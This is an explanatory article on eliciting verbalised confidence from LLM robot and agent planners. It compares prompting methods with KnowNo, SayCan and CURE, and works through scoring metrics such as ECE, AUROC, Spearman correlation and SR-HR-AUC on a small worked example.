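# Asking LLM planners how sure they are: vanilla, chain-of-thought, top-k, multi-step and self-probing confidence

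## LLM planners and the need for a confidence number

An LLM planner is a large language model (LLM) that turns an instruction and a description of the surroundings into actions for a robot or software agent. Its plans are sometimes wrong, and a wrong plan usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore want each plan to come with a number that estimates how likely it is to work. One simple way to get this number is to ask the model for it in plain language and have a program extract the figure, such as "85%", from the reply. A probability stated this way is called verbalised confidence. The procedure for obtaining it is called elicitation, and includes the wording of the prompt and any rule for combining several numbers.

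Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, named and compared five prompting methods that later work has kept using. Vanilla prompting asks for an answer and a confidence in one reply. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model reason in writing first, and self-probing asks for the confidence in a separate query after the answer. Top-k prompting asks for the k best guesses with a probability for each, while multi-step prompting asks for a confidence at every step of the reasoning. All five were first used for question answering, where answers are checked against an answer key. A planner is judged instead by the task outcome, which is whether the plan, once carried out, did what the person asked.

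### From an instruction to an action

In an example from *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a person in an office kitchen tells a robot, "give me something to drink". A Coke, a Sprite and an apple are on the counter. The LLM planner receives a text prompt with a few lines about the kitchen, including its two drawers and its landfill, recycling and compost bins, followed by a list of the objects on the counter and the instruction. The prompt restricts the planner's text reply to one of five verbs (pick up, bring, move, open, close), an object in view and, where needed, a destination. "Bring the Coke to the user" would be a complete plan, which separate software has to turn into arm movements.

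Other planners produce longer sequences. SayCan, an early kitchen system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google, answers a request for a Coke with three steps: find a coke can, pick it up, bring it to the user. It chooses each step from a fixed library of skills by multiplying two probabilities:

score of a skill = P(the skill is a sensible next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds from the current state)

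The language model supplies the first factor, and a separately trained value function supplies the second by estimating from the robot's camera image whether a skill will work. The robot executes the skill with the highest product, adds it to the prompt and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest product. SayCan already computes probabilities but uses them only to rank skills, so the robot still executes the best one when every option is poor.

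Software agents face the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that must either finalise a reservation or ask the customer about dates, budget or layovers.

### Execute, halt or ask

A confidence number gives the robot a basis for deciding not to act. In the kitchen, the robot can execute the plan, halt, or ask the person which drink they meant. The best choice depends on the consequences of each. If a failed delivery is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, and a question always leads to the right drink, then the robot should act only when the chance of failure is below 10%, or confidence is above 90%. This rule works only if the confidence number matches the actual success rate. If plans marked "90%" succeed only 60% of the time, the robot acts far too often.

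KnowNo, the best-known system for making this choice, uses the probabilities the model assigns to its options instead of asking for a number in words. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) have the model write four candidate actions, add "an option not listed here", and label the five with letters. They then ask the model which option is correct and read off the probability it assigns to each letter. Using 400 scenarios with known right answers and a statistical technique called conformal prediction, they set a cutoff so that the options above it include a right one in a chosen share of cases, for instance 85%. If only one option is above the cutoff, the robot acts on it. If several are, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right.

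The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the 400, that the text describes the scene correctly, that the person answers faithfully and that the robot can physically do what the plan says. The last assumption is false often enough to matter.

### Three ways for a plan to fail

The instruction is ambiguous, so the robot can bring the Coke when the person wanted the Sprite. Knowing more about kitchens would not have prevented this, but asking a short question would have. How much the ambiguity matters depends on who decides what counts as success. Ren and colleagues include a nearly identical case, "Bring me something to drink", with a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi on the counter, and accept any of the three. They treat "Put the Coke in the drawer" differently, because there are two drawers and the imagined user has one in mind. When Yin and colleagues check for ambiguity, they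 flag any instruction that more than one object or destination fits. They would flag the request for a drink, even though almost any choice would succeed under Ren and colleagues' rule. Low confidence in "bring the Coke" is therefore sensible if only the Sprite counts as success, but too low if either drink does.

The model can also be wrong about the task. It might bring the apple. Less absurd mistakes of this type occur in real tests. SayCan had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple, and it sometimes ended long tasks early, after fetching only one of two objects. In a higher-stakes example from Ren and colleagues, someone asks for "the bowl" to go in the microwave, and one of the two bowls on the counter is metal. Ambiguity and error overlap here, because a model that applied what it had learned about microwaves would not need to ask which bowl was meant.

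Finally, execution can go wrong, as when the robot correctly chooses the Coke but the gripper drops it. On a physical kitchen robot, Ren and colleagues found that 87% of plans were correct, with human help available, but only 76% of tasks succeeded. They put the success rate of the low-level actions at about 86%, and 0.87 × 0.86 is roughly 0.75, so failures of the hardware and its control software explain nearly all of the gap. Ahn and colleagues saw the same pattern with SayCan. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of its plans correct and 74% of its runs successful. In a real kitchen, those figures were 81% and 60%. Even a confidence score that perfectly tracked the quality of the plan would have overstated the chance of success, and by more in the real kitchen than in the mock one.

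A single stated number may mix all three. For example, if there were a 50% chance that the person would be happy with the Coke, a 98% chance that the model had otherwise understood the task and an 86% chance that the arm would succeed, the plan would have a 42% chance of success. A clear instruction that requires an awkward grasp could also have a 42% chance. The robot should ask the person in the first case, but asking wouldn't help in the second, where it should stop or hand the job over.

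It is also unclear which of these events the model's number refers to. Xiong and colleagues told their models that the confidence indicates "how likely you think your answer is true", which is clear enough for a trivia question. Yin and colleagues adapted this for their robot to "how likely you think what will you do is true". Actions are not true or false, so a model could reasonably take this as a question about what the person wants, whether the action is a sensible response, or whether the can will reach the person's hand, and we can't tell from the reply which interpretation it used.

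Yin and colleagues designed their own method, CURE, to keep the sources apart. It estimates task clarity (does the instruction pick out one object and one place?), task familiarity (does the task resemble those in the training data?) and the expected success rate of the plan. These do not line up exactly with the three failures above. Familiarity is at best a hint that the model may be wrong, and a success rate learned from past outcomes can fall because of poor planning as well as poor gripping. CURE also folds the estimates back into one score:

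U = 1 − α₁ · (1 − α₂ · A_amb) · p + α₃ · A_sim

Here U is the uncertainty, p is the expected success rate, and the three α's are weights that the designers tune. A_amb is higher for more ambiguous instructions. Despite its label, A_sim is higher for tasks that are less like the known ones. The final decision still depends on one number, but an engineer can see which term made it large, which isn't possible when a prompted model gives only "42%".

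### Reading a probability or asking for one

KnowNo's letters and a written "85%" are different kinds of evidence. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the sentence's token probability. This measures how likely the model is to use those exact words, rather than how confident it is in the plan they describe. "Bring the Coke" and "fetch the can of Coke" describe the same plan, but the probability is split between them. Longer sentences also tend to score lower simply because they are longer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) made this objection early, arguing that token probabilities express uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, while users need the uncertainty about the claim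 itself.

Lettered options avoid the problem because every answer is then one token long. In simulated tabletop tasks with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help in 79% of trials when it used letters, compared with every trial when it used the probabilities of full sentences with the same target for success.

Verbalised confidence also avoids this issue. The model writes the number as part of its reply, so the number can refer to the meaning of the plan however the plan is worded. But the number is itself generated text, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities or anything else. It may repeat how people in the training data talk about being sure. Experiments are needed to determine whether it carries information about success.

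Much of the appeal of asking models for their confidence was practical. By 2023 many researchers were working with commercial models that they could reach only through a company's interface, which often returned only text. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, wanted to compare stated confidence with the models' own probabilities, but had to estimate those probabilities by sampling ten answers per question and counting. Oh and colleagues still list access as the main obstacle to token-based methods, since most frontier models do not consistently provide the probabilities. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, availability depended on the settings. A developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message that the probabilities are not available for reasoning models, but the user who started another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them after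 turning reasoning off.

A second motive was that companies train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer and can push nearly all the probability onto the model's top answer, whether or not it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that one simple rescaling largely corrected this in models they had trained at Anthropic. But the rescaling requires the probabilities, so it doesn't help someone who sees only text.

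### How the five methods reached robot planning

Models originally had to be trained to state a confidence number in words. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence label equal to its actual success rate on that type of question. On unfamiliar question types, the model's stated confidence did better than two measures based on token probabilities on one test set and worse than both on the other. They reported that it was the first model shown to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed success rate.

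Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers. The model first answered a question. A new prompt then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. This method was the precursor of self-probing, but the researchers used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence rather than asking it to state a percentage. They tried percentages in words for a related task, predicting whether the model could answer a question at all, but dropped them when early trials showed no major gains. Self-evaluation improved when the prompt also showed several of the model's other attempts at the question.

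Tian and colleagues prompted chat models for probabilities without additional training. Their top-k prompt was based on the idea from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before committing to an answer. At about the same time, Xiong and colleagues compared this prompt with the other four on five models and found that no method was consistently best. Their questions ranged from arithmetic to professional law.

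Robotics researchers had meanwhile asked planners to express confidence in words, but not as a number. In one of the comparison methods in Ren and colleagues' paper, the planner labels its proposed action "Certain" or "Uncertain", and the robot calls a person if the label is "Uncertain". With only two labels, the operator has no threshold to adjust. In 2025, Yin and colleagues applied the five numerical methods to robot planning, rewriting the prompts for kitchen actions and testing the methods as baselines against CURE in simulated tasks. Their planners were open-weight Llama models, whose token probabilities anyone can read, so closed interfaces were no longer the reason for asking planners how sure they were.

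A baseline is a reference method that a new method has to beat to justify its extra effort. Xiong and colleagues offered their study as a baseline for future work on confidence, and their prompts suit that role because they need no training data or access to the model's internals, and most need only one call. But researchers presenting a new estimator usually run each baseline in one version, with one wording, and spend their tuning effort elsewhere. CURE also contains networks trained on data from the kind of task it is tested on, and the prompted planner never sees that data. A low score for self-probing in such a comparison therefore shows that one prompt did badly with one model, but it is weaker evidence about what asking a planner can achieve.

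## How a confidence number is scored against task outcomes

A planner's confidence can be poorly calibrated, meaning that it is higher or lower than the observed success rate. It can also discriminate poorly, meaning that it fails to rank successful plans above failed ones. Xiong and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination, but called discrimination "failure prediction".

Confidence numbers can have a small calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones, and they can separate them well despite a large calibration error. Suppose a model says 100% every time and is right 94% of the time, as GPT-4 roughly did on one of Xiong and colleagues' arithmetic tests. Its confidence is only 6 points too high, but because every answer carries the same number, the number can't help identify the 6% that are wrong. Conversely, a model that writes "2%" on every plan that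 later succeeds and "1%" on every plan that later fails is extremely underconfident but separates the two perfectly.

Ten imaginary plans are enough to work through all the usual scores.

| Stated confidence | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Six of the ten plans succeed, but the planner's average confidence is 86%, so it is overconfident. It still tends to give better plans higher confidence.

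### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the plans into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of plans in it:

ECE = Σ (plans in bin ÷ all plans) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

With one bin for each distinct value, the ten plans give an ECE of 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.28. A common alternative is ten bins of equal width. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses these for software agents. Round numbers then fall exactly on the bin edges, so the ECE depends slightly on the convention for assigning them. Here it is still 0.28 if 90% goes in the lower bin, but 0.26 if it goes in the upper one.

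A model that always outputs 100% confidence and is right 94% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06. If it always output 94%, its ECE would be zero.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c (as a fraction) and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = average of (c − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the ten plans score 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored with 50% written on every plan or the 0.24 with 60%. Unlike ECE, the Brier score gives a model its best expected score only when it states a plan's true chance of success. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p.

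The drawback is that the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to it for this reason when the aim is to judge ranking. In the example, 0.108 of the 0.275 comes from the gaps between stated confidence and success rate. The other 0.167 would remain even if each stated value were replaced with its true success rate, because successes and failures both received confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

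### Discrimination: AUROC and Spearman correlation

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the curve isn't needed to understand it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties settled by a coin toss, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains:

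AUROC = P(success higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Pairing each of six successes with each of four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 17 pairs, the two are tied in 4, and the failure has the higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (17 + 2)/24 = 19/24, or about 0.79. Chance is 0.5, which is also the AUROC when every task has the same confidence.

Spearman correlation replaces both confidence and outcome by their ranks and correlates the ranks:

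ρ = covariance of the ranks ÷ (standard deviation of the confidence ranks × standard deviation of the outcome ranks)

Tied items share their average rank, so all four failures get outcome rank 2.5 and all six successes get 7.5. The correlation for the ten plans is 3.5/(2.81 × 2.45), or 0.51. Yin and colleagues, who report this correlation for their robot tasks, print a well-known shortcut formula based on squared rank differences, which is exact only when there are no ties. Success-or-failure outcomes are nearly all tied, and on the ten plans the shortcut would give 0.58. Statistical software usually handles ties properly, so their published figures may well not come from the formula they print.

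When plans can only succeed or fail, even a perfect confidence ranking of a large number of plans, with no ties in confidence, has a Spearman correlation below 1.

- The outcome ranks take two values, N/2 apart, so their standard deviation is (N/2) × √(y(1 − y)).
- The confidence ranks run from 1 to N, so their standard deviation is about N/√12.
- The successes' average confidence rank is higher than the failures' by N × (AUROC − ½).
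- The covariance is y(1 − y) times the product of the two differences, N/2 and N × (AUROC − ½).

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ ≈ √(3y(1 − y)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

With a perfect AUROC of 1, the Spearman correlation is about √(3y(1 − y)), where y is the success rate. This maximum peaks at 0.87 when half of the plans succeed and falls to 0.52 when 90% succeed. A correlation of 0.45 would be middling for a planner with a 50% success rate but close to the maximum for one with a 90% success rate. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls Spearman correlation "numerically equivalent" to AUROC when labels are discrete. The two measures rank methods in the same order if the outcomes are the same and no confidences are tied, but their values differ, and the relationship between them depends on the success rate.

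### SR-HR-AUC, and why it is AUROC on another scale

Yin and colleagues designed SR-HR-AUC for a robot that can ask for help. The robot hands its least confident tasks to a person and does the rest itself. The help rate (HR) is the share of tasks it hands over. The success rate (SR) is calculated over all tasks, assuming the person always succeeds. The failures of Ren and colleagues' physical robot showed that this assumption is generous.

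In the example, the success rate starts at 60%. Handing over the plan with 70% confidence, a failure, raises it to 70% at a help rate of 10%. Handing over the two plans at 80% confidence raises it to 80% at a help rate of 30%, the two at 85% to 90% at a help rate of 50%, and the three at 90% to 100% at a help rate of 80%. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.87. Yin and colleagues compare this area with the areas under two reference curves. If confidence were random, the success rate would climb in a straight line from its starting value y to 1, with an area of (1 + y)/2, here 0.80. If every failure were handed over first, the success rate would reach 1 at a help rate of 1 − y and stay there, with an area of 1 − (1 − y)²/2, here 0.92.

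SR-HR-AUC = (actual area − random area) ÷ (perfect area − random area)

For the ten plans this is 0.07/0.12, or 0.58.

Yin and colleagues present SR-HR-AUC as a new metric and don't connect it with AUROC, but the connection follows from their definition. A failed plan lowers the success rate until the robot hands it over. If a share q of all plans has lower confidence than that failure, the failure counts against the robot from a help rate of 0 up to a help rate of q. The area above the curve is therefore the share of failures, 1 − y, times the average q. On average, half of the failures rank below a given failure, and so does a share 1 − AUROC of the successes. This gives

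area above the curve = (1 − y) × [(1 − y)/2 + y × (1 − AUROC)]

A random ranking has an AUROC of ½ and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Substituting these values and subtracting gives

actual − random = y(1 − y) × (AUROC − ½)

perfect − random = y(1 − y) × ½

SR-HR-AUC = 2 × AUROC − 1

The success rate cancels out, so the identity holds whether the planner succeeds on 10% or 90% of tasks. For the ten plans, 2 × 19/24 − 1 is again 0.58.

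Other fields used similar curves earlier. Traub and colleagues derive the expression for the area above the curve for classifiers that decline to answer their least confident cases. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, proves the "2 × AUROC − 1" identity for credit scores. His curve shows the share of defaulting borrowers a bank catches as it works upward from the lowest score, just as the robot catches failures by working upward from the lowest confidence.

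The identity lets us compare robot results with question-answering results, which are usually reported as AUROC. For example, vanilla prompting's SR-HR-AUC of 0.236 on the kitchen tasks corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. The identity also means that a table with both SR-HR-AUC and Spearman correlation contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because the two columns measure the same thing apart from ties and differences in success rate.

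Because the success rate cancels, SR-HR-AUC also doesn't measure how good the planner is. For example, a planner might succeed on 90% of tasks but have an SR-HR-AUC of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the planner in the earlier example. Most operators would still prefer it, because the area under its help curve is 0.96, compared with 0.87. This matters when comparing prompts, because a prompt that makes the model reason first can change the plan as well as the confidence.

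### Ties

Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly state confidence in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which means many plans share the same number. In an extreme case, reported in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight distinct confidence values over the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

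Ties leave the help curve partly undefined. Yin and colleagues' definition has no rule for which of the three plans at 90% the robot should hand over if it may hand over only one. Choosing at random gives the straight lines used above and matches AUROC's convention of counting a tie as half. If a program instead takes tied plans in the order they are stored, the SR-HR-AUC of the ten plans could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75, depending on that order.

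A stricter version of the score draws the success rate in steps instead of straight lines, because an operator who sets a confidence threshold has to hand over all three plans at 90% or none of them. With the same two reference curves, this lowers the example's score from 0.58 to 0.25. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps in a related score, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. In their tests, consistency, the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer, was the best of five confidence methods with straight lines and the worst with steps. They drew only four samples per item, so consistency could take very few values. Token probabilities, which hardly ever tie, scored the same either way.

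Straight lines seem right for comparing with AUROC, and for an operator who has a fixed amount of human help and can pick at random among tied plans. Steps suit an operator who can only set a threshold, and who may have few useful thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and brought accuracy to 97.9%. The next available threshold, the first to bring accuracy above 98%, rejected 39.7%.

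Ties can also make an AUROC depend on very few answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for small models that gave nearly every answer their top confidence value. All of the discrimination came from the 3–13% of answers that got a different value.

Ties affect Spearman correlation differently, by raising the highest value it can reach. A model that gave every success one number and every failure a lower one would reach a correlation of 1. A model that gave finer numbers and also ranked every success above every failure would reach at most 0.87. The correlation can therefore favour a coarse method over a fine one even when their AUROCs are equal.

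### What rescaling can repair

Suppose an engineer uses records of past plans to adjust the stated confidence numbers: 95% becomes 100%, 90% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 51%, 80% becomes 49% and 70% becomes 0%. On the ten plans, ECE drops from 0.28 to about 0.005. Because the new numbers keep the plans in the same order, AUROC, Spearman correlation and SR-HR-AUC don't change, and the robot hands over the same tasks at every help rate. The failed plan that was at 90% still ranks above the successes that were at 85% and 80%.

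The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling, meaning one that always turns a higher number into a higher number. A suitable one can repair ECE, but none can repair the ranking. (Rounding is not strictly increasing. It merges values and creates ties, which can change the ranking scores.)

The engineer can lower ECE knowing only that about 60% of plans succeed. Dividing every number by 100 and adding 60 percentage points puts all ten plans between 60.7% and 60.95%, so with ten equal-width bins they share one bin and ECE is below 0.01. Just subtracting the average excess of 26 points from every original number halves ECE to 0.14 when each value has its own bin. So if one prompt has a lower ECE than another, it may only have made an overconfident model write smaller numbers, which can't produce a difference in AUROC.

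Calibration still matters for a robot that acts on the number itself, such as one that asks for help whenever its confidence is below 90%. But an engineer can correct poor calibration using outcomes from similar tasks, ideally ones not used in the final test. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE still needs this correction. Its uncertainty formula can produce values above 1, so ECE and the Brier score would make little sense for it without rescaling. An engineer can use ranking scores to compare CURE's values directly with prompted percentages.

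### Easy tasks, hard tasks and good attempts

A high AUROC does not show that a model can tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. If every attempt at the easy task gets a confidence of 90% and every attempt at the hard one gets 10%, without looking at any of the attempts, the AUROC over all twenty is 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives the same calculation for two questions with ten responses each.

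The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, computed over pairs from all tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are. When a benchmark covers several models, they count a pair as "within" only if the model is the same too. In large benchmarks w is close to zero, and in the collections they studied more than 99.93% of pairs were between different model–task combinations. A predictor that knew only how often each combination had failed in its other runs reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on one of these collections. With one attempt per task, w is exactly zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that even a high pooled AUROC then measures only how well the scores rank different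 problems.

Pooling can even reverse the order of two methods. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this danger to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups changes when the groups are combined. In the example of the two programming tasks, suppose a second method ranks the ten attempts at each task perfectly, scoring them from 1 to 10, but its scores don't reflect which task is harder. Its within-task AUROC is 1, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.68, compared with 0.90 for the method whose scores don't depend on the attempts.

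The groups don't have to be single tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), the score for an attempt combined the agent's general ability with the task's estimated difficulty. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.806. Giving all tasks the same difficulty produced 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and that gives those numbers as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated but can't choose between two answers to the same question. They found a similar problem in real models, averaging over nine models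 and four datasets. Of the four methods they compared, asking the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 had the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005. But given a right and a wrong answer to one question, it favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a written score from 0 to 100. The best method, at 62.3%, used the probability that the model assigned to rating its answer 1, and its ECE was 0.030.

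The right measure depends on the decision. A robot choosing which of tomorrow's tasks to leave to a person needs to predict which ones it will probably fail, and it can do that by recognising hard tasks. Pooled AUROC, and therefore SR-HR-AUC, is suitable in that case. A robot choosing among three candidate plans for one instruction needs confidence scores that distinguish success from failure within a single task, and so does an agent deciding whether to abandon its current attempt. In long runs, confidence may also track how near the run is to its end. Hathidara therefore adds a comparison of attempts at the same task at the same step, so that neither an easy task nor a late step can raise the score.

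## Vanilla prompting, chain-of-thought and self-probing: one number for one plan

Vanilla prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and self-probing each produce one confidence number for one plan. They differ mainly in what text is in the model's context when it writes that number. The examples below illustrate this using the kitchen with a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, and the instruction "give me something to drink". The replies and percentages are made up, but the prompts are the ones Xiong and colleagues wrote for questions and Yin and colleagues adapted for robots.

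### Vanilla prompting: the action, then the number

The vanilla robot prompt describes the scene, gives the instruction, and asks the model for an action and its "confidence in this answer". The model must reply with the action on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on another, with no explanation. For example, it might answer "bring Coke to user" and "90%". A program then sends the action to the robot and stores the confidence as 0.90. The procedure takes one model call.

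The original version for questions works the same way. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model answers "3, 85%" when asked for the total number of bolts. Tian and colleagues similarly ask for a "best guess" and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct.

Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. Because the action comes first, the confidence number can take the action into account. If the confidence came first, the model would have to rate an action it had not yet written, so the number could at most reflect how hard the task looked. Kadavath and colleagues asked for that kind of number in their early trials with percentages, using the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?"

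The number may be largely settled before the model reaches the word "Confidence". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which Google's open model Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. At one token at a time, they shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence. Doing this at the line break straight after the answer changed the confidence the model later reported, but doing it one token later had no effect. They also copied the activity at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. They conclude that the model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for a confidence.

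Most of these experiments used trivia questions and, like vanilla prompting, ruled out written reasoning. If planners work the same way, a model given a vanilla prompt reports its first assessment of the Coke instead of assessing it again.

That first look may depend more on which answer the model chose than on whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test of a small Qwen model on trivia questions it had answered wrongly. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with another plausible wrong answer.

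### Chain-of-thought: the argument comes first

The chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to "analyze step by step" and requires the model to give an explanation before the action and its confidence. This still takes one call, but the reply is longer. The model might write that the person wants a drink, that the apple is food and that the Coke is a drink, then choose the Coke with 95% confidence. The program keeps only the action and the confidence.

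Xiong and colleagues chose chain-of-thought prompting because they reasoned that a model that understands the problem better should also have a better idea of how certain it can be, and because the method was known to make answers more accurate. Both reasons apply in the kitchen, where a model that thinks about the request may notice that there are two drinks.

But the model now gives its number after arguing for its own choice. The made-up explanation above supports the Coke and never mentions the Sprite, so a high number is the natural continuation. If the explanation had noted that both drinks fit and that the person didn't say which, the same action might have received 50%. Written reasoning can therefore raise or lower the number, depending on whether the model uses it to justify one option or to compare them. The robot prompt asks for an analysis before the action, but not for reasons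 the chosen action might fail.

The reasoning can also go elsewhere. Tian and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- The model reasons, then gives its guess and the probability in the same reply.
- The model reasons and gives its guess. A second request then asks for the probability, with the reasoning still in view.
- The model gives its guess without reasoning, then reasons just before it states the probability.

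Only in the last arrangement is the reasoning about the confidence and not about the answer.

### Self-probing: asking again about a finished answer

Self-probing takes two calls. In the first, the program asks the model only for an answer. In the second, which Xiong and colleagues make in a new chat, it shows the model the question with a "possible answer" and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Their prompt includes a request for brief reasoning before the number. In the kitchen example, the second call would repeat the scene and the instruction and present "bring Coke to user" as the possible answer. The model might reply that the Coke is a drink but the Sprite would fit equally well, and give 60%. The program keeps the action from the first call and the number from the second.

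The prompt also specifies that the number is for the answer shown, "not the one you think correct". Otherwise, the model in the new chat might prefer to bring the Sprite and write 90% for that, and the program would record 90% as confidence in the Coke. This mix-up can't easily happen in vanilla prompting.

Self-probing is based on the idea that people often spot errors more easily in other people's answers than in their own, because they get stuck in one line of thought. Xiong and colleagues present this as a common observation, without citing a study, and treat it as an assumption to test. A new chat partly recreates the situation of checking someone else's answer. If the first call used chain-of-thought and only the action is carried over, the model has to judge the choice of the Coke without the argument that led to it.

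The comparison with people is also weaker because the second chat uses the same model, whereas a colleague who checks someone's work knows different things and makes different mistakes. If the model hasn't learned that metal bowls are unsafe in a microwave, the second chat will lack that fact too. Kadavath and colleagues also suspected that a model's own answers are hard for it to classify because they may lie close to its boundary between true and false. They found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model doing the sorting. This may be partly because smaller models' mistakes are more obvious.

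Self-probing has the practical advantage, though, that its second call can rate any plan, including one from a different planner or a person, whereas the other two methods can rate only the plan the model has just written.

### Two versions under one name

Yin and colleagues describe self-probing as getting the confidence in "another independent chat session". The prompt in their appendix doesn't quite match that description. It begins with a description of the kitchen and the question "What will you do?", has a slot for the model's reply, and continues "According to your response, what is your confidence in this action?" The model must reply with the confidence only, so it has no room to reason about the action. The second request may have been part of the same chat, or the researchers may have pasted the whole exchange into a new one. Either way, the wording presents the action as the model's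 own.

| Method | Calls | What precedes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | scene, instruction, action |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | scene, instruction, reasoning about the task, action |
| Self-probing, Xiong and colleagues | 2 | question, answer, reasoning about the answer |
| Self-probing, Yin and colleagues | 2 | scene, instruction, action, a request that calls the action "your response" |

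The robot version of self-probing is therefore closer to vanilla prompting than to the original self-probing. In both the robot version and vanilla prompting, the model gets the scene, the instruction and the action, then writes a number without further reasoning. The robot version differs from vanilla prompting in that it first mentions the rating after the model has chosen its action, and it leaves out the note on what confidence means. A robot result for this version is weak evidence about whether reviewing the plan afresh, with reasoning, would help.

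Other researchers have used versions in between. The two-stage prompts of Tian and colleagues ask for the probability in a second round of the same dialogue. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence prompt repeats the question along with "an answer you previously provided", offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and rules out reasoning. As in the original self-probing, the model gets the answer in a restated question, but here it is told that the answer is its own.

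The confidence a model states can depend on whether the plan is marked as its own. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted that their models had no way to distinguish their own words from someone else's. Chat models have a way to do so because the chat format marks who wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open-weight models stated confidences averaging 18 percentage points higher when an identical answer appeared in the model's message instead of the user's. If the increase were the same for every plan, it would harm calibration but not change how the plans rank by confidence.

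### Reading "yes" against "no"

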